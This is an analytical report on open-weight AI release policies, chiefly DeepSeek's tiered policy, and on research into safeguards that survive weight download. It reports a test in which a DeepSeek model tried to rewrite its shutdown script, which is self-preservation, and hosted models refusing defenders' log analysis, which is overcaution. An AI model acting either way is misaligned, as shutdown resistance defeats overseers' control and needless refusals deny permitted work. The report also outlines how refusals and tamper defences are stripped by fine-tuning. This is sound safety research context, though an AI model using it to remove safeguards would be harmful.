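No one has measured the rates that would settle the question, but one incident gives some idea of how defenders are affected. When an autonomous agent broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, the company first tried to analyse the attack with commercial hosted models, which refused because the logs contained real attack code. It then completed the analysis with GLM-5.2 on its own machines. The incident shows that a hosted model's safeguards can delay defenders during an attack, though a single case can't show how often this happens.

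## How developers decide what to release

A developer with a finished model can keep it in-house, share it with selected organisations, sell access to it or publish the weights. It can reverse any of these choices except the last, because it cannot recall copies that others have downloaded. A company that withholds a model by mistake loses some customers and goodwill but can still publish later. A developer should therefore want stronger evidence of safety before publishing weights than before opening a hosted service.

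Until recently, few developers of open models had written down what evidence they would require before releasing one. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, lists twelve companies with published policies in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. None is Chinese, although Chinese companies make most of the strongest open models. Actualno's *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* cites the research firm SemiAnalysis, which found published safety tests for only 3.6% of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies. Many of the rest were presumably small or specialised models that hardly needed testing, but DeepSeek's V3.2 was not. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* found no sign that the company had tested V3.2 for safety before releasing it in December 2025. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* gave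 failing grades to DeepSeek, the American company xAI and the French company Mistral.

### DeepSeek's policy of December 2026

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on "systemic" risks, which are risks that could affect society as a whole. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that the company will approve its hosted service and its downloadable weights separately, so it may approve a model for its website but not for download. It separates the two decisions because its filters run on its servers and are not included with the weights.

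DeepSeek will test the model again with the filters off before it publishes any weights. About a week before the policy appeared, the safety organisation Concordia AI reported that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 12% of tests with the provider's filters on and in 40% with them off. A downloaded copy may do this even more often, because its owner can also fine-tune it.

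The tests cover cyberattacks, chemical and biological dangers, harmful manipulation (such as mass deception) and loss of control, which includes a model copying or improving itself on its own. In each area, DeepSeek compares the new model with the strongest open-weight model and the leading closed ones, then assigns it to one of three tiers. It rates each area separately because a model with middling overall scores could still be among the best at hacking. The conditions below combine accounts from ChinaTechNews, the Chinese technology site ITHome and Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026).

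| Tier | Capability in a risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Pass the ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the closed frontier | Red-line analysis, measures to reduce the risk, consideration of a staged release, approval by the ethics committee |
| L3 | Equal to or above the closed frontier | As a rule, no release, unless a red-line analysis shows a sufficient safety margin and the committee approves |

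In a red-line analysis, DeepSeek estimates the risk that would remain after its safeguards and compares it with the level it regards as unacceptable, called the red line. Inc. Russia reports that if the remaining risk of an L3 model is too close to the red line, DeepSeek may delay the release, publish a different version or restrict some of the model's abilities. It could still offer the original through its website if the hosted service passes a separate review.

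The weakest part of the policy is its threshold for release. DeepSeek sets no numerical limits, relies mainly on expert judgement and has not promised to publish its full analyses of L3 models. It also weighs the potential for misuse against the benefits to defenders, who can run an open model on their own machines. Considering those benefits is reasonable, but it gives the company more room to reach the answer it prefers.

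DeepSeek also considers how a model tends to behave. It distinguishes a model that can deceive from one that is also inclined to, according to a Chinese-language report, *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026). This distinction is sound for loss of control but offers little reassurance about misuse, because anyone who downloads the weights can change the model's inclinations by fine-tuning.

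DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs. They come from the company's management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and the committee may invite outside experts. The people who evaluate a model must be independent of those who manage its release. This should help evaluators resist pressure to meet a launch date, but all the regular members work for DeepSeek, which benefits from releasing models.

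Outsiders can see whether DeepSeek has published a model and whether the model card (the document that accompanies the release) contains the required statement of the risks assessed and the reasons for publication, but they can't see how the committee judged the safety margin. Once the weights are public, anyone can repeat the tests and embarrass DeepSeek if the results are worse than it stated. That comes too late to change the decision to release that model, though it may make the committee more careful about the next one.

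DeepSeek has not withheld any particular model under the policy (Exame, *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas*, 2026). L2 will probably be the most important tier, because a new flagship normally aims to beat the best open model, and open models still trail the closed frontier. L3 would therefore be rare unless DeepSeek caught up with the closed frontier in some area.

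### How a benchmark can rise in small steps

DeepSeek's lower benchmark is based on marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what people can already do with available models and tools. That risk should be small if a stronger model is already public. But the benchmark consists of other developers' releases, so it moves whenever one of them publishes something better.

Suppose experts score models' hacking ability from 0 to 100 and agree that no model scoring 75 or above should have public weights. The best open model scores 60. Three developers, A, B and C, have each decided to publish a model only if it scores at most 5 points above the best open one, reasoning that such a small step makes little difference.

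| Developer | Best open score before release | Score of the new model | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 64 | 4 |
| B | 64 | 69 | 5 |
| C | 69 | 73 | 4 |
| A | 73 | 78 | 5 |

After four releases, the best open model scores 18 points higher than the best one did at the start, which puts it above the level that everyone considered dangerous. Nobody broke a rule or misjudged a score. If A had finished the last model at the start, when the best open score was 60, it would not have released the model under its own rule.

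Releases in DeepSeek's L1 tier can't cause this climb by themselves unless a model is measured wrongly, because L1 covers only models weaker than the best open one. L2 releases can, because L2 covers models that set a new open record. Each L2 release also loosens the requirements for later ones. If the best open model scores 64, a model that scores 68 needs a red-line analysis and the committee's approval. Once B releases a model that scores 69, the model that scores 68 falls into L1 and needs neither. The upper boundary moves too, so a model that counts as L3 today will count as L2 once the closed frontier has passed it.

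The red-line test is meant to stop the climb by comparing each model with a fixed level of risk. Suppose all three developers require a margin of 5 points, so they can release nothing above 70. The models at 64 and 69 pass. The one at 73 fails, even though it is only 4 points better than the best open model, and the best open score can never rise above 70. This works only if the developers keep the line fixed as their models improve, which is harder when the line rests on judgement. DeepSeek's policy is also firmest at L3, where a missing safety margin normally rules out release. At L2 the policy requires the analysis but leaves more to the committee, and in this example the whole climb takes place in L2.

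A developer with no red line can undo other developers' restraint. If such a developer publishes a model at 80, a DeepSeek model at 79 falls into L1 and no longer needs a red-line analysis. Although the first release has arguably already done the damage, the second model may still add risk if it is cheaper to run or easier to modify.

Model size matters most for local use, but the tiers, as ChinaTechNews and Yicai Global describe them, don't depend on how much memory a model needs. A model that fits on a gaming card could be placed in L1 because it is much weaker than the strongest open model, yet still be far better at hacking than anything people could previously run at home. A developer could catch this by adding a benchmark that compares models of similar size, without changing the rest of the policy.

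### What other developers did in 2026

Several Chinese companies had become more cautious before DeepSeek published its policy. In November, the reporters Ding and Anderson described how Tencent had reduced the offensive cyber abilities of its Hy4 model before release and Moonshot had done much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. In August, Z.ai had reviewed the security of GLM-5.3 and warned organisations about vulnerabilities in their systems before publishing the weights, which gave them a short head start. Xiaojian Li, founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, said that removing hacking material from training data balanced cost and effectiveness well, but that no method could eliminate the risk.

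Alibaba went further and released its latest flagship Qwen model without weights. Safety may not have been the main reason. Earlier in the year, Alibaba had offered the most powerful Qwen 3.6 only through its own service, then published the weights of Qwen 3.8 Max and sought a share of the revenue from companies that host it. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thinks that business strategy best explains the decision on Qwen 3.6, since Alibaba has a large cloud business and can earn more by serving a model itself. According to Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, Chinese media had also reported a dispute inside the company in January between the technical team, which wanted to publish weights in full, and management, which cared more about income from hosted access. Commercial reasons can also lead a company to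 publish weights again, as Alibaba did with Qwen 3.8 Max.

OpenAI, Meta and Google each have their own criteria for releasing models. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it fine-tuned a copy to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, and found that even this copy stayed below the "high" risk level in its safety framework. This is more demanding than testing the model with its filters switched off, because it imitates what a determined user would do. OpenAI also argued that the model added little to what other developers' open models could already do.

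OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers four risk areas: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. DeepSeek's risk areas are almost identical. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for companies to assess the same four, which probably explains the similarity better than contact between the two companies.

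Under Meta's February 2025 framework, the company keeps a model at the "high" risk level internal until safeguards reduce the risk, and stops development of a model at the "critical" level. Meta reserves "critical" for models that would *uniquely* enable a catastrophe. This wording has the same weakness as a relative benchmark, because once one public model enables a catastrophe, no later model does so uniquely. Google's Frontier Safety Framework (version 3.0, 2025) sets levels of dangerous capability at which the company should protect a model's weights more strongly against theft. Publishing the weights would defeat this protection, so these levels in effect also limit open release.

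These policies therefore agree fairly well on which dangers to look for, but much less on how dangerous a model must be before its developer keeps the weights private. No common standard sets that threshold. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores twelve companies' policies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It observes that legislators increasingly base reporting duties on these policies. If so, vague wording in them creates legal problems as well as practical ones.

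### The July 2026 dispute

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. It performed close enough to the leading American models to alarm officials in Washington, some of whom considered banning Chinese open models. A group of companies responded on 24 July with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The number of signatories grew quickly, with Willison (2026) counting 235 on 2 August in *Open letters about AI development* and Microsoft reporting more than 270 the next day.

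The signatories argue that open weights let universities and small firms build on advanced models without training their own. They say open weights also put pressure on prices and keep customers from depending on a single supplier. They concede that the risks are "real and distinct" and that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse. But they oppose prohibition because attackers already use advanced AI, defenders need models of comparable ability, and open models let many teams find and fix weaknesses. They add that closed models can also fail or be breached without outsiders noticing, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

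Google and OpenAI first abstained, then signed the letter over the following weekend. Anthropic did not sign, and critics including David Sacks, an adviser to the White House, accused it of using safety to protect its business, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. On 27 July, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company had never advocated a ban and that open models without dangerous capabilities were "a public good". He agreed with the letter about access, competition and control, and accepted that banning American companies from using Chinese models would shield firms like his from competition and do little to stop criminals.

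Amodei asked instead for tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. The tests would cover cyber risks, biological risks and alignment risks, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. They would have to be global to be effective, and he thought even China might cooperate on preventing biological weapons because it shares that interest.

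The two sides disagree most sharply about whether broad access helps defenders more than attackers. The letter's example is cybersecurity, where defenders can use a capable model to find flaws and patch them within weeks. Amodei's is biology, where he fears a model could help someone weaponise a virus quickly while a defence would take years. Both could be right about their own example. If so, a developer should judge each area separately, as DeepSeek now intends to, rather than apply one answer to all open models.

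They also disagree about when there is enough evidence to act. The signatories support rigorous evaluation but want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". This is often sensible for a hosted service, because the provider can respond once harm appears. But if the weights have been published, harm may be demonstrated only after the developer can no longer do anything about that model. Tests before release avoid this delay, but they only predict harm, and a cautious regulator could block many useful models because of a poor prediction.

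Amodei proposes applying the same rule to open and closed models, but does not discuss how it would affect them differently. If a closed model fails a test for hacking ability, its developer can add filters, check customers' identities and try again. The developer of an open model can only remove the ability from the weights or withhold them. This difference reflects the actual risk, so it isn't a reason to exempt open models, but it explains why their supporters distrust a test that sounds neutral. Amodei's statement supports exempting less capable models, including those from start-ups and academia, which would considerably reduce the burden.

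Commercial interests predict most of the positions in the dispute, as Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) observes. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and Amazon and Microsoft rent out the servers. On the day of Amodei's reply, Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance with more than 25 other companies to promote open models as defensive tools, though it also said that the world needed closed ones. Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to closed models. Two days before the letter, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that OpenAI was warning policymakers about powerful open models, so OpenAI's signature is hard to read as a change of mind. A company that favours tests could still sign the letter, which opposes prohibition and "premature restrictions".

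### What governments require before release

In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which developers may give the government access to advanced models up to 30 days before release. The benchmark for dangerous cyber abilities is classified, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reported that only participating companies would see the details. In early August, officials told companies that open-weight models were exempt but might be added later, according to *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026).

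The voluntary American review process exempts open-weight models, the one kind of release that a developer cannot undo. A 30-day review could be especially useful for these models, because officials could warn the owners of vulnerable systems before everyone had the weights. The best argument for the exemption is that the process would not reach the Chinese companies that make the strongest open models, so including open weights would mostly slow down their American competitors. Keeping the standard secret also makes the process less useful for coordinating developers, because companies outside it can't copy a standard they aren't allowed to see.

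The US government also lacks a way to stop publication. A rule issued in January 2025 would have required export licences for the weights of advanced closed models, but it did not cover published weights, and the government withdrew it two days before it was due to take effect. Cheung and Wang conclude that the United States has no legal tool for controlling model weights.

The EU regulates developers more directly. Its AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document them for the authorities and for companies that build on them. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from this, but must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. They lose the exemption if the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10^25 operations. The provider must then test the model (including with simulated attacks),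 assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. It can release the model without a government's permission, but must be able to justify the decision afterwards.

The threshold fits large models better than those that run at home. By a standard estimate, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of training text. A model with 27 billion parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens therefore needs

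6 × (27 × 10^9) × (36 × 10^12) ≈ 5.8 × 10^24 operations

That is a little over half the threshold, though distillation may have given the model abilities that recently required a much larger one. The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as systemic, but only after it notices the danger.

The Chinese government could stop open releases but has so far chosen not to. Webster gives several reasons. Open models have won Chinese companies users and goodwill around the world. Officials probably believe that surveillance and identity checks would defeat any attempt to use such models against the Party. Because Chinese models trail American ones, officials can also expect new dangers to appear in the United States first, which would give them time to block a release. He expects officials to intervene only when security risks they can't otherwise reduce outweigh the economic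 and reputational benefits.

That point may be approaching. In October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce proposed banning the export of AI tools capable of attacking critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. The draft would also let the government restrict the overseas deployment of language models it considers "world-leading". Its effect on open models depends largely on whether officials treat uploading weights to a foreign website as an export. If they do, the government would decide whether the most capable models are released, and DeepSeek's committee would make the final decision only on the rest.

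The draft follows a debate among Chinese legal scholars about controlling models in tiers. At a court roundtable in May, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed that developers only register basic open-source technology, submit frontier technology to export controls and a security assessment, and in principle keep technology that bears on national security closed. Huang Li, another scholar, wants a list of forbidden releases, including any model whose weights could help someone work out how to make components of biological or chemical weapons. Her test is based on what a model can do, so it would not loosen as other developers published stronger models. By contrast, a model leaves the "world-leading" category as soon as others catch up, however dangerous it remains.

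### Rivalry and antitrust law

Even if developers largely agree about the dangers, rivalry makes it difficult for them to promise one another not to publish models above a certain level. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes safety as a collective action problem, in which all the developers would gain from cooperating but each believes that it does better by defecting. A company that is behind also has commercial reasons to publish. Li Zixuan, a product director at Z.ai, said that the success of DeepSeek's R1 persuaded his company not to stay closed, and that American customers would not accept a Chinese company's hosted service anyway. Developers can also continue to sell their own services after publishing. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* explains that Moonshot can still sell subscriptions and access through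 its own servers after others begin to host its models.

The number of developers makes agreement harder still. *Red Lines* (2026) counts at least seven in China with strong open-weight systems. If just one of them misjudges the risk, it can release a model that the others would have withheld, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse.

American antitrust law limits what companies willing to coordinate may do. It prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a joint promise to delay or withhold a product resembles a cartel's agreement to restrict supply. A good motive is not a complete defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price, and rejected the argument that such competition endangered public safety. A court might treat a narrow agreement about dangerous models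 more leniently, but company lawyers have good reason to avoid a test case.

Without an agreement, each company can still set and publish its own policy, as DeepSeek has done, and others can copy it if they find it sensible. Companies can also share testing methods, which carries less legal risk than sharing decisions about when to launch models. A government can require the same tests of every developer, so competitors don't need to agree among themselves. This argument for compulsory testing doesn't depend on distrust of open models. The legal site Lawfare discusses another option, a safe harbour that would protect specified kinds of safety cooperation from antitrust liability.

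Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes a condition for such protection. American developers that claimed it could cooperate on safety and on preventing theft and distillation of their models, but they would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent evaluators had tested each one. The think tank argues that businesses choose Chinese models partly because American open releases are too irregular to plan around. It wants the new models to be strong enough to beat Chinese alternatives, safe enough to publish and no threat to the developers' intellectual property, but admits that the range of models meeting all three conditions may be narrow.

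The proposal would give closed developers something they want in exchange for a public benefit, and both sides could easily see whether a company had kept to the schedule. It would also bring independent tests to American open models, which the voluntary framework exempted in August.

The schedule is the riskiest part. A company that would lose its legal protection by missing a promised release date has an incentive to treat an ambiguous test result as a pass, so the independent evaluators would need the power to postpone a release without penalty to the developer. The aim of beating Chinese models also creates a rising benchmark. If each American release had to outperform the best Chinese open model, and Chinese companies then tried to overtake it, developers in both countries would make increasingly capable models publicly available. Each new American record would also move some of DeepSeek's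 unreleased models from L2 into L1, where they would no longer need a red-line analysis. The evaluators could prevent American releases from contributing to this by applying a fixed limit on dangerous capabilities, whatever China had published, though the Chinese model would then sometimes remain the better one.

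## What safeguards remain after a model is downloaded

Some people who download a model will try to undo its safeguards, and how well the developer can stop them depends on the kind of safeguard. The filters around a hosted model stay on the server. A developer can publish a filter with the weights, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) notes that anyone who has the model can easily switch it off. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026), a joint document by Concordia AI and Z.ai, still describes such filters as useful because they prevent accidental misuse and deter people with little skill.

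Trained refusals remain in the downloaded weights, but they change only how the model responds and leave its knowledge intact. Tests by the Financial Times in May 2026 showed that people can remove these refusals cheaply, and Casper and colleagues report that thousands of published text models have their safeguards disabled. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that when OpenAI removed the refusals from a copy of gpt-oss-120b, the copy refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its general abilities. A company can also accidentally weaken refusals by fine-tuning a model on harmless material.

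Knowledge that the model never acquired is harder for a user to restore, because somebody has to find the missing material and teach it to the model. The compliance condition can include this extra cost. If c is the inconvenience of a safeguard, qL the expected penalty for removing it and r the cost of removing it, a user leaves it alone when

c ≤ qL + r

On a home computer q is close to zero, so protection depends almost entirely on r. For trained refusals r is small, and it gets smaller once somebody publishes an altered copy, because everyone else then only has to download it. Most defensive research is meant to make r large.

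### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports the main experiment on filtering training data. The researchers wanted to produce a model that knew little about biological weapons but was otherwise normal. A program first searched every training document for blocklisted terms, such as "pathogen". More than 90% of documents contained fewer than two of these terms and went straight into the training set. The simpler version of the filter discarded the rest. In the more precise version, a small language model read the flagged documents from the last phase of training and put the harmless ones back. This checking added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

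The researchers then trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on filtered text and one on the full, unfiltered text. To measure dangerous knowledge safely, they used a public set of multiple-choice questions about related but harmless biology. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, when guessing should score 25%, so they removed the questions that a model could answer without reading them. In a harder version, where the models could not compare the options, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not lower their scores on general knowledge and common sense.

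The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge by fine-tuning them on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that the filter had removed, over 10,000 steps (a step is one adjustment of the weights). The models remained resistant throughout, for more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards that developers add after training.

This was still a small attack in absolute terms. It took 17 hours on two data-centre chips, or about $100 at an assumed $3 per chip per hour. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect the main obstacle to be getting the text. The questions and documents they borrowed had cost other researchers over $200,000, and they estimate that an attacker might need tens of thousands of dollars and considerable expert help to assemble something similar.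 That would be a large obstacle for an individual, but not for a government or a well-funded group, and a group that already employs the experts needs the model's help less.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered training data more precisely, removing single words and phrases instead of whole documents. Their models were too small to show dangerous abilities, so they tried to remove medicine while keeping biology. The largest model had 1.8 billion parameters and scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. It predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. When whole documents were removed instead, the equivalent fraction was about 1/30. Both kinds of filtering worked better as the models grew, which is encouraging because the models people run at home are already much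 larger.

A model may not need to understand a dangerous subject to recognise and refuse questions about it. In one experiment, a model that had never seen medical words refused medical questions twice as often as an unfiltered model given the same refusal training. It apparently learned to tell familiar subjects from unfamiliar ones, which is enough to refuse questions about a whole field but not to separate safe questions from unsafe ones within it.

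OpenAI's result was less encouraging. The company roughly halved the amount of biology in several of the data sources for gpt-oss, yet the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without this reduction. The two results are compatible, because halving the material on a subject still leaves a model plenty to learn from, and o4-mini may have differed in other ways. But they show that a developer's statement that it "filtered" its data is not very informative unless the developer also reports how much it removed and what the model could still do afterwards.

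Filtering also seems to work on knowledge rather than behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues tested models from another team that had filtered toxic text out of the training data. These models did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. The researchers suspect that precise scientific facts come from a small share of documents, whereas a model can pick up rudeness or a willingness to help with crime from almost anywhere in the training data.

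### Training a model to resist changes

Developers have to filter training data before the expensive part of training, so many researchers have looked for protection that can be added to a finished model. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) sets out what such protection must achieve. The attacker has the weights, chooses the training data and number of training steps, and wants a model that answers harmful requests and is still generally capable. A defence can succeed either by making harmful answers hard to learn or by making the model lose its general ability when the attacker trains it to give them.

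"Unlearning" methods try to erase a subject or scramble the way the model processes it, but further training can undo their protection. In *Deep Ignorance*, one such method, circuit breaking, slightly outperformed filtering on multiple-choice biology questions before anyone tampered with the models. Its protection quickly failed when the researchers fine-tuned the model on ordinary encyclopedia articles, while the same fine-tuning had no effect on the filtered models. In Rathi and Radford's experiment, undoing a leading unlearning method took one-thirteenth as much retraining as undoing the removal of medical words. Tse and colleagues conclude that unlearning tends to hide knowledge rather than remove it.

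O'Brien and colleagues also tried to strengthen their filter by training the model on false biology. This did not help and often raised the model's scores on the dangerous subjects, perhaps because even false text exposed it to the vocabulary.

Claims that a defence resists tampering need outside testing. According to Casper and colleagues, researchers who propose defences often report that their methods withstand thousands or tens of thousands of steps, but the best last only several hundred when other researchers attack them. A defence that stops the attacks its designers thought of can still fail against a slightly different one. *TamperBench* (2026) tries to correct this with a common set of tests, applying nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models, including some with added defences.

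Other proposals assume that the user can't access part of the model. The method in *Gradient Immunity* (2026) protects a small set of weights that matter for safety and leaves the rest open to fine-tuning. The paper excludes attackers who delete, bypass or replace the protected part, on the grounds that these attacks would take far more resources than ordinary fine-tuning. Even if that is true, someone who owns both the device and the file can still try them. Encryption could in principle enforce the restriction. But Casper and colleagues report that one form of it, which lets a computer work on data without decrypting it, is practical only for models with tens of millions of parameters, roughly a thousandth the size of a good laptop model.

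EleutherAI, the research group behind the filtered models, complains in its blog post *Deep Ignorance* that most researchers have adapted techniques designed for hosted models, and that users can undo these even by accident. The evidence so far supports this criticism. Resistance training may still be worth adding, since it takes the developer little effort and stops careless users from removing safeguards by accident, but a developer can't base a decision to publish on it.

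### Modules that a developer can delete

Filtering has a commercial drawback. A company that wants to sell virology expertise to vetted laboratories and publish a model without it would have to train two models. With four sensitive subjects, there are 16 possible combinations, each of which would need its own training run. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), at Anthropic and the research company AE Studio, propose a method called GRAM for producing all 16 versions from one run.

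GRAM adds a small module for each sensitive subject to every layer of the model, next to the main block that handles everything else. If x is the input to that part of the layer, its output is

core(x) + m₁A₁(x) + m₂A₂(x) + m₃A₃(x) + m₄A₄(x)

where A₁ to A₄ are the modules and each m is 1 if the module is switched on and 0 if it is off. During training, text about virology always updates the virology module but updates the general weights only some of the time (half the time in the main experiment). Most of what is specific to virology therefore ends up in its module. A developer can keep the module on its own servers and delete it from the copy it publishes, so that users download a model from which that part is missing.

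The researchers first tested GRAM on children's stories, with four story topics standing in for dangerous subjects. They scored each model on a topic by the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to reach the same accuracy, so 1 means no loss. GRAM scored 0.95 on topics it was meant to keep, against 0.96 for separately filtered models. They then trained an 800-million-parameter model on web text, code and scientific papers, with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Deleting a module worked nearly as well as never training on its subject, and the gap between kept and deleted subjects widened in models of up to 5 billion parameters.

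Training the model on filtered text and then adding a small detachable set of weights for each subject is simpler, and did about as well in the main tests. GRAM had its clearest advantage when the researchers removed the labels from half of the training data, as might happen with text from the internet. Filtering then missed much of the unlabelled material, and the filtered models scored 0.85 on subjects they were supposed to lack. GRAM scored 0.60, because a module that has begun to specialise in a subject also absorbs most of what the model learns about it from unlabelled text.

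These results are further from practice than those for filtering. The simulated attacker had only about half a million tokens of text, about 1/600 of the amount in *Deep Ignorance*, and Roland and colleagues expect a better-equipped attacker to recover some of the knowledge. They measured how well the models predicted text on a subject, which is only a rough guide to what someone could do with them. They also do not yet know whether the separation survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In July 2026, Anthropic's chief executive cited the method as a promising way to make open models safer. According to the company's summary of the research, however, Anthropic has not used GRAM in any product and is not sure that it ever will.

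### Testing the worst case before release

Before releasing a model, a developer can remove its safeguards and measure what it can then do, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss-120b. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company checked whether an attacker could raise the model to the "high" risk level and whether the release would significantly advance what open models can do in biology.

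Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker who could not train such a model from scratch but had skilled staff, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. They took the attacker's role, using OpenAI's best training methods. For biology, they gave a copy of the model expert material and practice using a web browser. For hacking, they trained a copy on 264 puzzles from security competitions and blocked websites that published the solutions.

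The biology copy improved considerably, mostly because it no longer refused and could search the web. It beat o3, a closed OpenAI model below the "high" level, by one point on one of four internal tests and scored lower on the other three. It was slightly ahead of the best open models overall, but still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. The hacking copy barely improved. Neither it nor o3 completed an attack in simulated networks without hints.

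The researchers list some weaknesses in their study. They did not fine-tune the rival open models, so they probably overstated how much gpt-oss added to what was already available. But they did not try to restore the biology texts they had filtered out, and their training data were limited, so a patient attacker might have got further. They also warn against judging each release by its marginal risk alone.

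The comparison with o3 is also out of date. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes OpenAI's June 2026 flagship, tested with the company's filters off, as highly capable on all of SecureBio's biology and biosecurity tests. Open models trail closed ones by months, so a developer that repeated the worst-case test today might not get a reassuring result.

Published reports show few developers using adversarial fine-tuning to test how dangerous their open models could become. In 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no frontier open-weight model other than gpt-oss whose developer had reported such a test before release. Expectations have risen since. In November, Tse and colleagues called these worst-case tests a necessary step before publishing weights, in a document co-written by Z.ai, one of the strongest open developers. They recommend repeating the tests whenever the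 training data, training methods or tools change, and setting the danger threshold lower than for a hosted model. DeepSeek's tests without filters do not meet these recommendations.

Tse and colleagues also recommend opening access in stages, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3. Vetted security partners tested the model first, customers then got access through Z.ai's servers, and Z.ai released the weights last. This gives the developer time to act on what the testers find, but only until it releases the weights.

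### Objections to filtering

The most serious objection to filtering training data is that a model can look up what it was not taught. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions, each with a passage containing the answer, and the filtered models answered well. Circuit breaking stopped the models from using the passages, but no combination of defences they tested held when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passages. A person running a model at home can do both, with no provider to notice.

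O'Brien and colleagues reply that if a search tool can find the information, so can the user, and the model then adds little. This is convincing for a single fact in a single paper, but less so for a long project, where the difficulty is knowing what to search for and how to combine the results. Casper and colleagues give a better reply, that human experts search their own field more effectively than outsiders do, so a model that lacks knowledge of a field may also be worse at researching it. They had found no direct test of this in large models. OpenAI's study gives some reason for doubt, since web browsing was one of the two main sources of its model's gains in biology. However, that model had lost only part of its biology data and still had considerable knowledge of the subject.

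Filtering training data also suits biology better than hacking. Writing secure software requires knowledge of operating systems, networks and common programming errors, and attackers use the same knowledge. When OpenAI's model failed at hacking, it was usually because it managed time poorly, used tools clumsily or gave up too early. Developers are working hard to fix those faults because they also hurt the model's ordinary work, and filtering out hacking texts would not keep the faults in place. GRAM did separate cybersecurity from other subjects, but the researchers used academic papers on security and did not test whether the model could carry out attacks.

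Even an imperfect reduction in a model's hacking ability slows down beginners, and Tencent and Moonshot evidently considered it worth the effort. Filtering works best in biology, where defences take longest to build.

A third objection is that filtering removes useful knowledge. The simpler filter in *Deep Ignorance* discarded 8 to 9% of documents, many of them harmless. General tests showed no damage, but they would be unlikely to reveal a gap that matters only to a virologist. More precise filtering helps, and Rathi and Radford's models lost only a little ability in biology. But Casper and colleagues find that filtering has had durable results when it removed whole fields but not when it removed narrow topics, which limits how selective a developer can be. Supporters reply that the few people who need the missing knowledge could get it from a hosted model after an identity check. This is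 reasonable for most researchers, but not for a hospital or laboratory that runs its model locally because its data must not leave the building.

Finally, a sufficiently capable model might work out the missing knowledge. A LessWrong reader raised this possibility in *Does GRAM remain useful when models become capable of learning continually*. Experiments haven't settled the question because the filtered models studied so far have been far too weak. A model could probably reinvent a hacking technique, which it can test on the computer it runs on, more easily than a biological result that somebody had to discover in a laboratory. If so, the protection will again last longer in biology.

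### Which safeguards need the user's consent

| Safeguard | Does it need the user's consent? | What it takes to get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Filter published with the weights | Yes | Switching it off |
| Trained refusals | Yes, in practice | A little money, or a download of an altered copy |
| Training to resist changes | Yes, if the user has some skill | Several hundred steps of fine-tuning in outside tests |
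| Knowledge filtered out or held in a deleted module | No | Expert data, documents that supply the answers, or another model |
| Weights withheld after a worst-case test | No | Theft, or another developer's release |

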